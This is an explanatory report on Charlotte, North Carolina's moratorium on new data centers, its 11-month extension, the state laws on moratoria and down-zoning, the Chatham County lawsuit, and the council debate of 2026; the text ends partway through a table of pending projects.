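# Charlotte's 11-month extension of its data center moratorium

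## Data centers in Charlotte and how the city regulated them before 2026

On October 26, 2026, the city council of Charlotte, North Carolina, voted unanimously to extend its moratorium on new data centers, which temporarily stops the city from accepting, processing or approving applications for them. The moratorium began on June 8 and was due to end on November 5. *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (Turner, 2026) gives the new end date as October 18, 2027. Council members wanted more time to work out how to regulate the industry and to see what the state legislature would do first, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026).

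### What a data center does

A data center is a building that houses computers for storing and processing data, along with the cooling, network links and backup power they need. When someone plays a video online, a server in a data center finds the file and sends it back. In the 1990s most people kept their programs and files on their own disks. Cloud services later moved these to computers elsewhere, according to a video on the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) page. Hospitals, schools and businesses now depend on those computers daily.

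AI has raised demand for data centers because training and running large models takes far more computing than storing files does. Rob Cox, an energy researcher at UNC Charlotte, said in WFAE's *North Carolina data center developers are moving hyperscale projects forward at hyperspeed* (2026) that until recently most new data centers were for "storing grandma's pictures at some level", and that the shift to AI is only beginning. The article also reports that a Meta facility that opened in Forest City in 2012 used 30 megawatts (MW) in 2024, while a developer has proposed a 900 MW project in Edgecombe County. The Charlotte Post (2026) counted more than 20 new projects announced in the state since the start of 2025. Nationally, more than 4,000 data centers were running by late 2025 and developers were building or planning nearly 3,000 more, according to Axios' *What even is a data center?* (2026).

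Planners and developers sort data centers roughly by size and customer. The commercial real estate association NAIOP Charlotte, which has an interest in the outcome, gives one set of ranges in REBIC's *Data Centers in the Charlotte Region* (2026). An edge data center draws between 0.05 and 5 MW, often covers less than 100,000 square feet, and sits near its users so that data travels a shorter distance. Some fit inside office buildings. A colocation facility rents space to many customers, typically banks and other large firms, and draws up to about 100 MW. Hyperscale campuses start at around 100 MW, serve companies such as Google or Microsoft, and can cover hundreds of acres.

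These boundaries are loose and change over time. Central Pines Regional Council's *Defining Data Centers* (2026), a guide for local governments in the Raleigh area, puts older hyperscale sites at 20 to 50 MW, which would fall within NAIOP's colocation range today. Utilities now receive requests for campuses of 300 to 1,000 MW. A 300 MW campus running around the clock would use about as much electricity in a year as 250,000 homes. The guide also treats dense AI computing centers as a separate type, with a smaller floor area, heavier cooling needs and a power load that rises and falls quickly.

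Charlotte's planners use the edge, colocation and hyperscale labels too. In slides for a June 1 committee meeting, the City of Charlotte (2026) listed four pending projects: a 3 MW edge site of up to 40,000 square feet, a 12 MW colocation building of 165,000 square feet, and two hyperscale campuses of more than a million square feet each. The campuses would need roughly two to five times as much power per square foot as the smaller buildings, so square footage alone is a poor guide to how much electricity a site will need.

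Data centers differ in cooling as much as in power. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and older designs remove that heat by evaporating water, which passes through the system two to five times before it evaporates or goes down the drain. In a closed-loop system, the operator fills the pipes once, and heat exchangers pass the heat to the outside air. NAIOP Charlotte argues that closed loops are making concerns about water use obsolete for new buildings. But the City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026), a staff presentation to a council committee in August, describes a trade-off in which designs that use less water tend to use more energy, which NAIOP's guide does not mention.

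Water use can vary widely between sites. Staff told the council that one Charlotte campus could use as much as 1.2 million gallons a day in summer, Turner (2026) reported in *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns*. Meta's Forest City site used about 4 million gallons in all of 2024, which the Charlotte campus would use in a little over three days at that peak rate.

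### How many the city had, and why developers come

Counts of Charlotte's data centers range from 13 to 45. Bisnow's *Charlotte Approves 150-Day Pause On New Data Center Projects* gives 40, citing the television station WCNC. Two commercial directories differ: Baxtel's *Charlotte Data Center Market* lists 45 facilities, and Inflect's *Data Centers in Charlotte* lists 30 locations. Kadoa's *US Datacenter Tracker*, which relies on building permits and public records, lists only 13, with none under construction. That is probably too low, since builders were working on a large campus in the University City area by the spring of 2026. The directories may count too many, because a "market" can extend past the city limits and one building can hold several providers. A range of 30 to 45 seems reasonable. WFAE puts the statewide total at about 100.

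Much of the older demand came from banks. NAIOP Charlotte attributes the local operations of Digital Realty, a large colocation company, to the region's concentration of banking customers, and the fiber-optic lines laid for those banks now attract other users. Teran's *AI demand tests Charlotte grid* quotes Steve Smith, an executive at the contractor McKenney's, who lists the area's advantages as that fiber network, available power, competitive rates for heavy users and plentiful land near the city. Smith's firm profits from such construction, but his list is plausible. Teran is more cautious and considers Charlotte a viable market but not yet a primary hub. Inflect, which sells data center services, pitches the city as an alternative to Northern Virginia for companies that want a backup site.

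Companies first built the larger campuses in the countryside. WFAE's *Inside North Carolina's data center boom* (2025) describes a corridor of them west of Charlotte, in Catawba and Caldwell counties, where furniture and textile mills used to dominate. The corridor includes Apple's campus in Maiden.

Data centers appeal to local governments mostly because they add taxable property. Robert Combs, whose firm The Keith Corporation develops such sites, told a NAIOP panel that one parcel would have had an assessed value of about $150 million as the warehouse his company had planned. He expects its value as a data center to be at least $1.5 billion. Data centers create few permanent jobs. Axios, citing the city's presentation, reports that a typical facility has 20 to 50 employees and that technicians earn about $54,000 to $80,000.

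### One definition for every size

Charlotte's data center rules are in its Unified Development Ordinance (UDO), the single code of zoning and development rules that took effect on June 1, 2023. The UDO replaced several older ordinances, according to the City of Charlotte's *Zoning Ordinance* page. It uses the term "telecommunications and data storage facility" instead of "data center", and defines it as "a facility, accessed only by employees, that houses computer systems and associated components" for sending and receiving information. Its examples range from telephone switching equipment to cloud storage and server farms.

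That definition does not mention floor area, power demand or water use. The code therefore treats a small telephone switching station and a 400 MW AI campus as the same use, and a district that allows one also allows the other, subject to general limits such as height and setbacks (the required distance between a building and the edge of its lot).

People on opposite sides of the moratorium debate objected to regulating all data centers alike. NAIOP Charlotte warned that a single framework for edge sites and gigawatt campuses would either overburden the small ones or under-regulate the large ones, and suggested separate treatment for facilities of about 20 MW or more. Sustain Charlotte, an advocacy group that supported the pause, asked the city in *Charlotte Needs Time to Get Data Center Policy Right* to focus on buildings whose main business is data processing and leave alone the server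 rooms of hospitals, universities and offices. City staff evidently saw the same problem, since they proposed exempting facilities that mainly support an organization's own operations when they drafted the pause in June.

Charlotte had defined data centers before it adopted a moratorium. Staff compared it with twelve other North Carolina cities, towns and counties that had adopted moratoriums, and none had defined data centers beforehand. But Government Technology reported in April 2026 that Charlotte had no regulations specific to data centers and no overall plan for where they should go. The city's general rules on landscaping, screening and tree preservation did apply to them.

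The early definition also made data centers harder to restrict later. The city had named the use and allowed it in certain districts, which gave landowners there a right to it, and a 2024 state law on down-zoning now makes such rights hard to take back.

### By right, or by rezoning

A use is allowed "by right" when a property's zoning already permits it. The developer submits plans, and city staff approve them if they meet the written standards. The City of Charlotte's *Unified Development Ordinance* classifies these decisions as administrative, meaning that officials establish the facts and apply "objective standards". The council does not vote on these projects, and staff cannot reject a compliant one on the grounds that neighbors object.

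Before the pause, data centers had this status in eight zoning districts, including Uptown, the city's central business district, and land next to homes, according to Axios' *Charlotte City Council will vote on 150-day data center moratorium*. Residents near these sites had no hearing to attend. This caused little trouble while the data centers were small. "We've always had data centers, but not at the scale that we're seeing now," council member LaWana Mayfield said in June, according to Axios' *City of Charlotte bans new data center construction for 150 days*.

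Where the zoning does not allow a data center, the developer must ask the council to change the property's zoning. Staff have described rezoning to the Charlotte Zoning Committee as a legislative procedure, which means that the council makes a political choice and can refuse. The steps are public. The City of Charlotte's *Rezoning Petition 2026-010* (2026) page, which covers an ordinary case involving a four-acre site in the north of the city, shows a public hearing on May 18, a Zoning Committee session on June 2 and a council decision on June 15.

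A rezoning also lets the council attach negotiated conditions, which by-right projects don't have. For example, the plan the city approved for the University City campus under petition 2023-030 limits data center floor area there to 2.5 million square feet.

How often data centers went ahead without a council vote is less clear than the public debate suggested. In the staff's list of four pending projects, only the Uptown colocation building was going ahead by right. The council had approved rezonings for both hyperscale campuses, in 2023 and 2025. But Axios' *Charlotte City Council to finally debate data centers freeze* (2026) called American Tower's rezoning request for the 3 MW edge site one of the rare cases that needed city approval. Antoinette Mingo, a University City resident, told Axios, "We really didn't have a say in this," about the campus near her, which the council had voted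 on in 2023.

Her complaint may be more about notice than the lack of a vote. She also faulted Duke Energy and the builders for not being open about the effects on the community. Four projects are too few to show much about how the city's existing data centers won approval. The by-right rule still mattered for large projects, because the UDO's definition did not reserve the eight districts for small ones.

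### Who controls what

Zoning rules control where a data center can be built and what surrounds it. Most of the issues that worried residents in 2026 are partly or wholly outside the city's control.

| Body | What it controls |
|---|---|
| City of Charlotte | Zoning, including height, setbacks and screening; tree preservation; outdoor lighting; noise limits |
| Charlotte Water, the city's utility | Water and sewer service, including impact studies for large users and charges for the upgrades they need |
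| Mecklenburg County | Air quality permits; certificates of occupancy for finished buildings |
| State of North Carolina | The building code; environmental law, within federal limits; the zoning powers that cities hold; regulation of electric utilities |
| Duke Energy | Power supply and the connection of new sites to the grid |

Charlotte owns the water utility and must find the water for cooling, but the state building code governs the choice of cooling system, so staff told the committee in August that the city cannot require a particular one. The city can study a large user's demand before connecting it and recover the cost of new pipes and treatment. It has more control over noise and can issue a violation when sound passes a set limit, with tighter restrictions near schools, houses of worship and medical facilities. For exhaust from backup generators, the operator needs an air permit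 from the county, and the city cannot change the underlying air standards without state or federal authorization.

The city has the least control over electricity. A developer applies for power to Duke Energy, the regional utility, which charges a non-refundable $100,000 fee to study the request, according to NAIOP. Even a project that needs only a new substation then waits two to three years. Duke now requires data centers to pay for the substation work that serves them. The North Carolina Utilities Commission, a state regulator, oversees how Duke recovers the wider costs of serving very large customers.

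Axios reported that in May 2026 Duke was tracking 7.6 gigawatts of data centers across its service area, 5 of them already under construction. Charlotte's four pending projects come to between 0.7 and 0.9 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of that total.

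## The state laws that govern a pause and limit new zoning rules

One state statute lets Charlotte pause data center applications while it rewrites its zoning code. Another, in force since December 2024, lets landowners veto many of the changes the city might want to make.

### What a moratorium ordinance must contain

The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria* allows a local government to temporarily halt any development approval required by law, but not for the purpose of writing new rules for housing. The length of a pause must be reasonable given the conditions behind it, and no longer than the government needs to resolve them. The statute sets no maximum. Charlotte's pause and its extension total a little over 16 months.

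*Hit the Pause Button* (Lovelady, 2023), a UNC School of Government guide, gives two typical reasons for a moratorium: development has outpaced water and sewer capacity, or a high-impact industry is interested in a place whose ordinance does not address that industry. Charlotte only partly fits the second, because its code already defined data centers and allowed them in eight districts.

The ordinance must include four statements at the time of adoption:

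1. The problems that make the pause necessary, which alternatives the government considered, and why it found them inadequate.
2. Which approvals the pause covers, and how halting them will help.
3. An end date, and why the pause needs to last that long.
4. What the government will do during the pause, and on what schedule.

The governing board must also hold a public hearing. For a pause of 60 days or less, one newspaper notice at least seven days before the hearing is enough. A longer pause, or an extension that brings the total above 60 days, needs the same notice as an ordinary zoning change. For these, *N.C. Gen. Stat. § 160D-601* requires a notice once a week for two successive weeks, the first 10 to 25 days before the hearing. This longer procedure applied to both of Charlotte's votes because the first pause was 150 days.

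The moratorium statute has two emergency exceptions. A local government facing an "imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety" can adopt a pause of up to 60 days without a hearing, but the sentence on longer pauses has no such exception. If a threat is imminent, a pause can also cover projects that would otherwise be exempt. A city would have trouble using either exception against data centers, because their demands on water and power usually begin after years of planning and construction.

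Anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a state court to block it, and the court must expedite the hearing. The local government has to show that it followed the required procedure, whereas in most lawsuits the person suing would have to prove the violation.

### Projects that can continue

Unless there is an imminent threat, a moratorium does not apply to a project with any of the following:

- A valid building permit.
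- A special use permit application that the government has accepted as complete. (These permits are for uses that need case-by-case approval.)
- An approved site-specific vesting plan, which protects the right to build what the plan shows.
- Substantial spending in good-faith reliance on an earlier valid approval.
- A subdivision plat, a map dividing land into lots, that the government accepted for review before it called the hearing on the moratorium.

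The spending exemption is the hardest to apply because the statute does not specify how much spending is substantial or how closely the earlier approval has to match the project.

Developers who filed a complete application before the pause began but qualify for none of these exemptions have to wait until the city resumes processing. A state rule called permit choice then lets them pick between the rules in force when they applied and the amended ones, so a moratorium may only delay their projects.

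### The test for an extension

Charlotte's staff summarized the test for extending a moratorium as a good-faith effort toward the original goals, plus new facts and conditions. The statute does require new facts and conditions, but its other requirement is stricter than a good-faith effort. The local government must have taken "all reasonable and feasible steps proposed to be taken in its ordinance".

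A city might promise in its ordinance to commission a noise study, then do other useful work instead, even though it could have commissioned the study. That city might pass the staff's version of the test but would probably fail the statute's. It would have a better case if it had tried to commission the study and found no qualified consultant, because the statute excuses steps that were not feasible. A city that promises too much in its first ordinance may therefore find it harder to extend its pause.

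The staff's summary also leaves out the requirement that the extension ordinance repeat the same four statements and identify what is new. The statute describes what must be new inconsistently, as "new facts and conditions" in one sentence and "new facts or conditions" in the next. It also doesn't say whether slow progress counts as a new fact. It is safer to cite something that happened after the first vote, and the Charlotte council's reasons in October have to be judged against that standard.

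### Why new rules may need an owner's consent

Down-zoning is a zoning change that reduces what an owner may do with a property. State law already stopped people from requesting a down-zoning of a neighbor's land without the neighbor's consent, but a council could still down-zone land on its own initiative (Lovelady, 2024, *Limits on "Down-Zoning"*).

Senate Bill 382, which became Session Law 2024-57, ended that power. Most of the bill dealt with other subjects, including hurricane relief. The governor vetoed it on November 26, 2024, and legislators overrode the veto on December 11, when the zoning provision took effect. According to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Disaster Relief-3/Budget/Various Law Changes*, a summary by legislative staff, a local government now needs the written consent of affected owners for a change that does any of these things:

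- Lowers the density of development allowed on the land.
- Reduces the permitted uses.
- Creates a nonconformity on land outside a residential district. A nonconforming building or use is one that was legal when it began but does not meet the current rules.

The law applies to changes to a zoning code's text as well as changes to the zoning map. The North Carolina League of Municipalities' *Legislative Bulletin* (2024), which opposed the provision, stressed that every owner has to agree. A change to one parcel may need only one signature, but a text amendment covering several districts could need one from every landowner in them, so a single refusal could block it.

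Supporters see the consent rule as protecting people who bought land expecting to use it in a certain way. Carolina Journal's *New NC law protects property rights by limiting local down-zoning*, an opinion article, argues that the rule makes zoning more predictable for homeowners and businesses. A later piece in the same outlet, *NC's down-zoning ban*, argues that the law goes well beyond curbing abuse and burdens smaller municipalities most. House Bill 24, which would repeal the provision, went to the House rules committee in May 2025, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Restore Down-Zoning Authority* (2025).

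The limits apply to zoning laws adopted after June 14, 2024, according to the National Law Review's *New Year Resolutions Triggered by Senate Bill 382*. Charlotte's UDO took effect a year before that date, so its list of by-right uses is the baseline for deciding whether a new rule takes away a use.

### What the city could do with one parcel

A hypothetical owner has a vacant ten-acre lot in one of the eight districts where the UDO allows data centers by right. The owner has not applied for anything and will not consent to any loss of rights. The 2024 wording is still new, so what follows is a prediction of how a court would read it.

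The city almost certainly cannot remove data centers from the list of permitted uses for this lot. The statute defines down-zoning to include a reduction to "fewer uses than were allowed under its previous usage". The word "allowed" suggests that the comparison is with the old zoning, in which case it doesn't matter that the lot is empty. However, "previous usage" could also refer to what the owner was actually doing with the land.

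Whether the city could narrow the use is less clear. One option would be to keep data centers as a permitted use but cap them at 20 MW, the size at which NAIOP Charlotte suggested separate treatment. The city could argue that the number of permitted uses has not changed, since the UDO treats every data center as the same use. The owner could answer that the amendment made a 100 MW data center illegal. A limit on floor area would be riskier for the city, because a court might also treat it as a reduction in density. Requiring a rezoning or a special use permit for large data centers would raise a similar dispute, since the owner would lose the right to build one without approval from the council or a board.

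The statute's reference to "fewer uses" helps the city. The legislative staff's summary helps the owner because it describes a reduction in the "range" of uses. However, *Senate Bill 382* (McRee, 2025), the staff attorney's version of the same analysis, says that it is not an official statement of legislative intent. The owner probably has the stronger case overall. ECO TIP West LLC's *Complaint* (2026) against Chatham County cites a 2024 state Supreme Court decision for the principle that courts should read ambiguous land-use rules in favor of the free use of property. A court might well apply the same principle to an ambiguous statute about owners' rights.

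If the lot already had a 30 MW data center, the cap would be much harder to defend. The building would become nonconforming, which the statute treats as down-zoning outside residential districts. The city could try to avoid this by exempting existing buildings, but that would not help with the vacant lot.

Requiring more studies is the safest of these options because an owner who has to submit a water or noise study can still build the same data center at the same size. But staff could not reject a compliant by-right project just because its study predicted heavy water use. To act on the findings, the city would need a standard, such as a noise limit at the property line. If that standard were so strict that no large data center could meet it, the owner could argue that the city had indirectly narrowed the permitted use.

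The city has more discretion over data centers where the UDO does not already allow them, because an owner there has no existing right to build one and would need a rezoning.

### The lawsuit against Chatham County

Chatham County, west of Raleigh, adopted a one-year moratorium on February 11, 2026, covering data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mining in its unincorporated areas (Chatham County, 2026). The county's *Data Center Moratorium* page says that large data centers can strain infrastructure and supplies of water and energy, and that staff need time to study suitable standards before any projects get permits.

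ECO TIP West, a land development company, sued on April 23. It wants to build a data center of about 750 MW, including cryptocurrency mining, on land zoned for heavy industry. The following timeline comes from the complaint, which gives only the company's side. In September 2025 Duke Energy told the company that it needed confirmation from the county that the zoning allowed the project. ECO TIP asked the county for this in late October, when it needed a quick answer to keep its place in the queue for power. The county issued a zoning interpretation on October 29 and an addendum the next day, which confirmed that data processing was a by-right use on the site because public water and sewer were available.

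County commissioners added a discussion of a moratorium to their agenda at a meeting on January 20. According to the complaint, the county manager told them a pause would affect no active projects, although he had known about this one since October. The manager first suggested six to eight months, and the commissioners settled on a year. ECO TIP submitted a site plan at 3:09 p.m. on the day of the February hearing, before the vote. The county later took the plan off a review board's agenda.

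The complaint makes nine claims, two of which are for attorney's fees. Several concern the moratorium itself:

- **Defective wording.** The clause imposing the pause refers to the approval of "new zoning regulation", while the statute only allows a pause on development approvals such as permits. The ordinance uses the correct term elsewhere, but the company argues that the inconsistency makes it void.
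- **Missing reasons.** The ordinance says that the county looked for alternatives and found none, without naming any that it considered.
- **Excessive length.** The county planned to spend six to eight months on a text amendment that the company says would take 90 days or less.
- **Lack of authority.** The county cited water and electricity use as its main reasons, but it controls neither.
- **Down-zoning.** The 2024 law says that a local government may not even "initiate" a down-zoning without consent. The company argues that pausing applications in order to end by-right approval does exactly that.

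Some of these arguments would be weaker against Charlotte, which owns its water utility, although it has no more control over electricity than Chatham does. The down-zoning claim poses the greatest threat to other local governments. If a court accepted it, a city could not use a moratorium to prepare any rule that would need owners' consent. The claim seems weak, because a pause does not itself change the permitted uses and the city may adopt something milder. But it would give cities a reason not to announce at the outset that they intend to end by-right approval.

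The remaining claims concern ECO TIP's own project. The company says it has a vested, or legally protected, right to finish what the county approved, and that its site plan entitles it to permit choice. It also claims the spending exemption, citing invoices for $11.3 million and more than 20 county, state and local approvals. In a separate constitutional claim, it accuses the county of privately planning the pause with data center opponents to stop the project.

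The spending exemption looks like the company's best argument, though the county could have disputed it. Most of the listed approvals date from 2022 and 2023 and cover demolition, grading, roads and utility lines, which almost any industrial tenant would need. The county did not confirm the data center use in writing until October 2025, so it could have argued that most of the money went into preparing an industrial site, not a data center. But the statute requires only good-faith reliance on "a prior valid development approval", which does not have to name the final use.

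Before the lawsuit, the county's attorney wrote on March 17 that the planning department had reviewed the company's exemption request and decided that the project was not exempt. The complaint criticizes this answer for giving no analysis. The county had not formally responded in court when North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) reported on the case in May.

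By September a state judge had ruled for the developer. Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* reports an exemption in its headline, but its summary says the judge "rejected" the moratorium. An exemption would free one project and leave the pause in place for everyone else, and it would probably depend on ECO TIP's particular permits and spending. A ruling that the moratorium was invalid would be a warning to every local government with a similar ordinance, although a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. An exemption seems more likely because the headline is more specific than the summary. It is unclear whether the county has appealed.

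Chatham County is still working on its rules. Stuckey (2026) reported in *Chatham County Roundup* on December 1 that commissioners had recently held a public hearing on how to handle data center development. Its moratorium is due to expire on February 11, 2027.

A proposed moratorium in Forsyth County failed around the end of September after the county attorney warned of possible legal challenges, according to *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (Laissle, 2026). When a challenger wins such a case, state law requires the court to award attorney's fees if the city or county violated an unambiguous limit on its authority or denied an applicant permit choice.

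## How the council came to adopt a 150-day pause, April to June 2026

Charlotte's pause grew out of a dispute over the smallest of the four projects staff listed in June. American Tower, a telecommunications company, owns 58 acres on Hood Road in east Charlotte, about a mile from the Reedy Creek Nature Preserve. The property has a wireless tower and a small data storage building. In the fall of 2025, the company asked the city for commercial zoning on the property so it could add a data center of up to 40,000 square feet.

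### The Hood Road request

Collin Brown, the company's lawyer, presented the plan to 50 neighbors over Zoom on December 1. According to American Tower's *Official Community Meeting Report*, he said the building would store data for wireless carriers and for small and medium-sized businesses, and compared it to the IT room in an office building. He also argued that houses, which the existing zoning allowed by right on most of the land, would affect the neighborhood more than the data center would. Neighbors asked about home values, utility bills and wildlife. Some feared that a much larger data center would follow, and Brown answered that anything above 40,000 square feet would need another rezoning.

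A few neighbors wanted the back of the property to stay residential, and by March American Tower had agreed. Its *Overall Rezoning Exhibit* (2026) confines commercial zoning to 12.4 acres and leaves the other 45.7 residential, with no construction proposed there. The company also accepted a 40-foot height limit and committed to closed-loop cooling.

Opposition kept growing. The local Party for Socialism and Liberation, a group of about 60 people, started a petition against the rezoning. It had more than 3,200 signatures when WSOC-TV covered it ahead of a hearing planned for April 20. Turner (2026) put the number above 4,000 on April 17 in *Company behind controversial new data center in east Charlotte*. By late May it was nearly 6,000, according to WHQR's *Charlotte residents demand moratorium on data centers during public hearing*.

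One complaint was that the company would not say how much electricity the building needed. American Tower said it would use 2% of the power of a hyperscale data center, but a second, smaller petition, *Stop the Data Center in East Charlotte's Backyard*, objected that this was not a figure in megawatts. City staff later put the figure at 3 MW, which is 1% or less of what either of Charlotte's two hyperscale campuses would draw. If anything, the company's comparison overstated the building's power use.

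WFAE's *East Charlotte residents protest data center development during rezoning hearing* (2026) reported that residents who protested on April 20 also complained that they had not heard from American Tower about the project. The company had mailed notices to nearby property owners in November. Its mailing list includes several corporate landlords with Arizona addresses, so some tenants near the site may never have seen a notice.

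American Tower had hoped for a public hearing in January. It postponed the April hearing to May 18, saying it wanted more time to meet with the community, and then postponed it again to June 15.

### The tie in April

On April 27, council member Dimple Ajmera, who lives near the Hood Road site, moved to schedule a public hearing on data centers in general, the first step toward a pause. The council split 5–5, with Renee Johnson absent, and Mayor Vi Lyles, who votes only to break ties, voted no. She said she was uncomfortable discussing the subject without research and that staff would not have recommendations for another three to six months, according to Government Technology's *Charlotte, N.C., Mayor's Vote Chills Data Center Moratorium*.

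The members who voted no with her were Dante Anderson, Ed Driggs, Malcolm Graham, James Mitchell and Kimberly Owens. They were open to considering a pause later. Driggs thought stopping might be right but said the council did not know which projects were already under way. Owens worried about the message a moratorium would send. She also thought pushing data centers offshore could be riskier for residents than finding good sites locally.

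Supporters were less patient. JD Mazuera Arias, whose district includes Hood Road, had raised data centers with the city attorney when he took office in December, and LaWana Mayfield had brought up the subject in 2023.

The tie made the council look more divided than it was, because nobody had voted on a pause itself. Johnson's absence may also have decided the result. She praised the moratorium in June as "people-first leadership", so she might well have cast a sixth vote in April, and Lyles would have had no tie to break.

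### What changed by June

Two weeks later, on May 11, the council voted unanimously to hold the hearing on May 26. Ajmera again made the motion, and this time Driggs seconded it, according to tldrgov's *City Council Business Meeting* (2026), an online record of the meeting.

By then the council had more of the information Driggs and Lyles had asked for. Staff described the University City campus's water demand, the projects the city had already approved, and the limits the 2024 down-zoning law placed on new rules. Duke Energy was invited but did not attend, Axios reported.

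Outside pressure on the council was also growing. Orange, Rowan and Swain counties had all adopted one-year pauses shortly before the April tie, and Durham adopted a 60-day pause in May. Charlotte was in a drought, with restrictions on water use, which gave residents an immediate reason to worry about how much water data centers use. It is hard to say whether the briefing or public pressure influenced the council more, because both reached it in the same few weeks.

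Some business leaders saw a broader political shift. Rob Nanfelt, head of the Real Estate and Building Industry Coalition (REBIC), linked the proposed pause to the council's 6-5 rejection of toll lanes on Interstate 77 and complained of "radical and angry socialists" at the hearing, according to WFAE's *Charlotte votes raise questions about business influence and 'the Charlotte Way'* (2026). Graham, usually considered friendly to business, told the station that the corporate community was now in the passenger seat in some cases. Mazuera Arias welcomed the change as a wider sharing of power.

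In *Data center pause highlights growth debate*, Fahey (2026) adds that local politicians would need the support of influential Democratic groups in the 2027 mayoral race. But on the night it adopted the pause, the council also voted 10-1 to give two companies $3.9 million in incentives. Liz Morrell, a policy researcher at the Charlotte Urban Institute, told Fahey that the pause reflected worries about data centers more than a general turn against development. That seems the better explanation, though both could be true.

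### The May 26 hearing

Thirty-six people spoke at the hearing, and all but five supported a pause, according to Bisnow's *Charlotte Locals Speak Out Against Data Centers*, which took the count from the Charlotte Ledger. Some of the five may have been neutral, since the Ledger's Ashley Fahey said in WFAE's *Speakers at public hearing mostly in favor of data center moratorium* (2026) that about five people spoke "either neutrally or against". WHQR counted at least three opponents.

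The ratio is a poor measure of opinion in the city. About 50 protesters had gathered outside beforehand, and people in the chamber shouted over speakers who opposed the pause.

Several supporters proposed specific rules. Kasey Moraveck of the Southern Environmental Law Center suggested that the city create a separate industrial category for hyperscale data centers and require a special use permit for each, which would guarantee a public hearing. Robert Dawkins of the advocacy group Action NC wanted developers to generate renewable energy on site, obey strict water limits and sign community benefits agreements. Others asked for health studies and a cap on size. Some wanted the council to cancel approvals it had already given, but state law does not allow it to do that through a moratorium.

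One speaker said that a 300 MW campus would use enough electricity to power a city of 750,000 people, WSOC-TV (2026) reported. That roughly matches the Central Pines estimate of 250,000 homes, assuming three people per home and counting only household use. Another speaker said that the Moores Chapel campus, which Digital Realty is building near the airport, would eventually grow from 400 to 750 MW, but the staff's list includes only the 400 MW.

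### The case against a pause

Many of the skeptics at the hearing came from the real estate industry. Collin Brown, who represented American Tower on Hood Road, told the council that data centers were becoming critical infrastructure like utilities and roads. Bobbi Jo Lazarus, who represents developers, argued that the city could not support modern business and education while "stepping backward" on infrastructure, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Charlotte Residents weigh in on proposed data center moratorium*.

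Bruce Thompson, a public policy lawyer at the firm Parker Poe, developed the same argument in WHQR's *Charlotte City Council to host public meeting on 150-day data center moratorium* (2026). He had represented wireless carriers and remembered residents who liked having phone service but did not want the towers near them. He said the data has to be stored somewhere, and the place that stores it gets the taxes. Google is the largest property taxpayer in Caldwell County, and Apple is the largest in Catawba County.

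Thompson accepted that a moratorium could give officials useful time but worried about how investors would interpret it. He said that developers took North Carolina's 18-month pause on wind energy in 2017 to mean no new projects for three to five years and went to other states. One lawyer's recollection is weak evidence of what an industry did, but a company could reasonably assume that a short pause may become a long one, as happened when Charlotte extended its 150-day pause by 11 months.

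Larry Shaheen, an attorney for REBIC, objected on legal grounds, telling the council that it had no authority to stop projects already started or to change certain zoning classifications. If he was right, the pause would not stop the large campuses that had alarmed people, and the months of study could not lead to the end of by-right approval that many of those people wanted. The city would then be risking a lawsuit like Chatham County's for little benefit.

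Mazuera Arias responded to this on May 11 that "legal risk should not take precedence over human risk." But residents gain nothing from a rule that a court strikes down. A better reply is that the city could still write standards for issues such as noise without removing anyone's right to build. Staff cited the need to review such standards as one reason for the pause.

Nanfelt's position was milder than his newsletter. He told Fahey he had no problem with a task force to work out regulations, which he said made "all kinds of sense". His concern was what the city intended to do after a moratorium. Other opponents at the hearing also asked the city to work with the industry on standards first.

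The ordinance had to address alternatives to a pause, so the council needed a good answer to the obvious one, which was to keep taking applications while writing the rules. In its slides for the June 1 committee meeting, the City of Charlotte (2026) gave several reasons for a pause but named no alternative it had rejected. If the ordinance didn't name one either, a developer could make the same objection that ECO TIP made against Chatham County.

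Pausing applications made sense because developers who knew that new rules were five months away would otherwise have had every reason to file early and use permit choice to keep the old ones. They still had a smaller opportunity to do this. *Charlotte City Council inches closer to 150-day data center moratorium* (Montes Lara, 2026) reports that Deputy City Manager Alyson Craig told the committee on June 1 that anyone who submitted full construction plans before the pause began would be exempt. The May 11 vote gave developers four weeks' warning, though that is not long to prepare plans for a large building.

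### The terms of the June ordinance

The council adopted the pause unanimously on June 8. None of the five members who had voted against a hearing in April voted against it. In WFAE's *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day data center moratorium*, Victoria Watlington said the pause would let people agree on the facts before they argued about policy. Ajmera wrote in *Why Charlotte Pressed Pause on Data Centers* that she was not against technology and that the question was whether the city had the right policies to manage it.

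The pause applied to every "telecommunications and data storage facility" as defined in the UDO, from edge sites to hyperscale campuses. It was to end on November 5, or earlier if the council adopted specific standards for data centers. Existing data centers could keep operating, and developers could keep building exempt projects.

Although state law does not require it, staff also proposed exempting facilities that mainly support an organization's own operations. The exemption covers businesses, institutions, government bodies, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, as long as they do not offer data processing as a primary service to users elsewhere. For example, a hospital could add a server room for its patient records, but a company could not build a data center to rent servers to hospitals. Sustain Charlotte had asked for much the same distinction.

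The exemption depends on who uses the computers, not how much power they draw. Under the wording staff proposed, a bank could apparently build a large data center for itself during the pause, while American Tower could not build a 3 MW one for its customers.

The City of Charlotte divided the 150 days into two halves:

| Dates | Planned work |
|---|---|
| June 8 to August 22 | Study the effects of data centers and the rules that other communities use; form a working group from several departments |
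| August 23 to November 5 | Propose any changes to city code or policy, then take them through a public hearing and a council vote |

The city's Office of Sustainability led the working group, which included planners, Charlotte Water, the city attorney's office and county health officials. Staff also promised to consult residents and to have an environmental consultant do independent research.

Lyles had said in April that recommendations were three to six months away. Six months from that meeting was October 27, nine days before the pause would end, which would not have left the council enough time to give notice of a hearing and adopt new rules. Even if the recommendations had taken three months, staff would have had only about three more to turn them into an ordinance and get it through the council.

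### The projects it stopped and the ones it did not

A week before the vote, staff showed the committee what would happen to the four data centers then in the pipeline:

| Project | Type | Building size (sq ft) | Expected power | Status and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerHouse, University City | Hyperscale | 1,250,100 | 300–500 MW | Exempt: council approved a rezoning in 2023 |
| Digital Moore's Chapel | Hyperscale | 2,340,000, plus 224,000 of offices | 400 MW | Exempt: council approved a rezoning in 2025 |
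| Digital Uptown | Colocation | 165,000 | 12 MW | Exempt: by-right project already in permitting |
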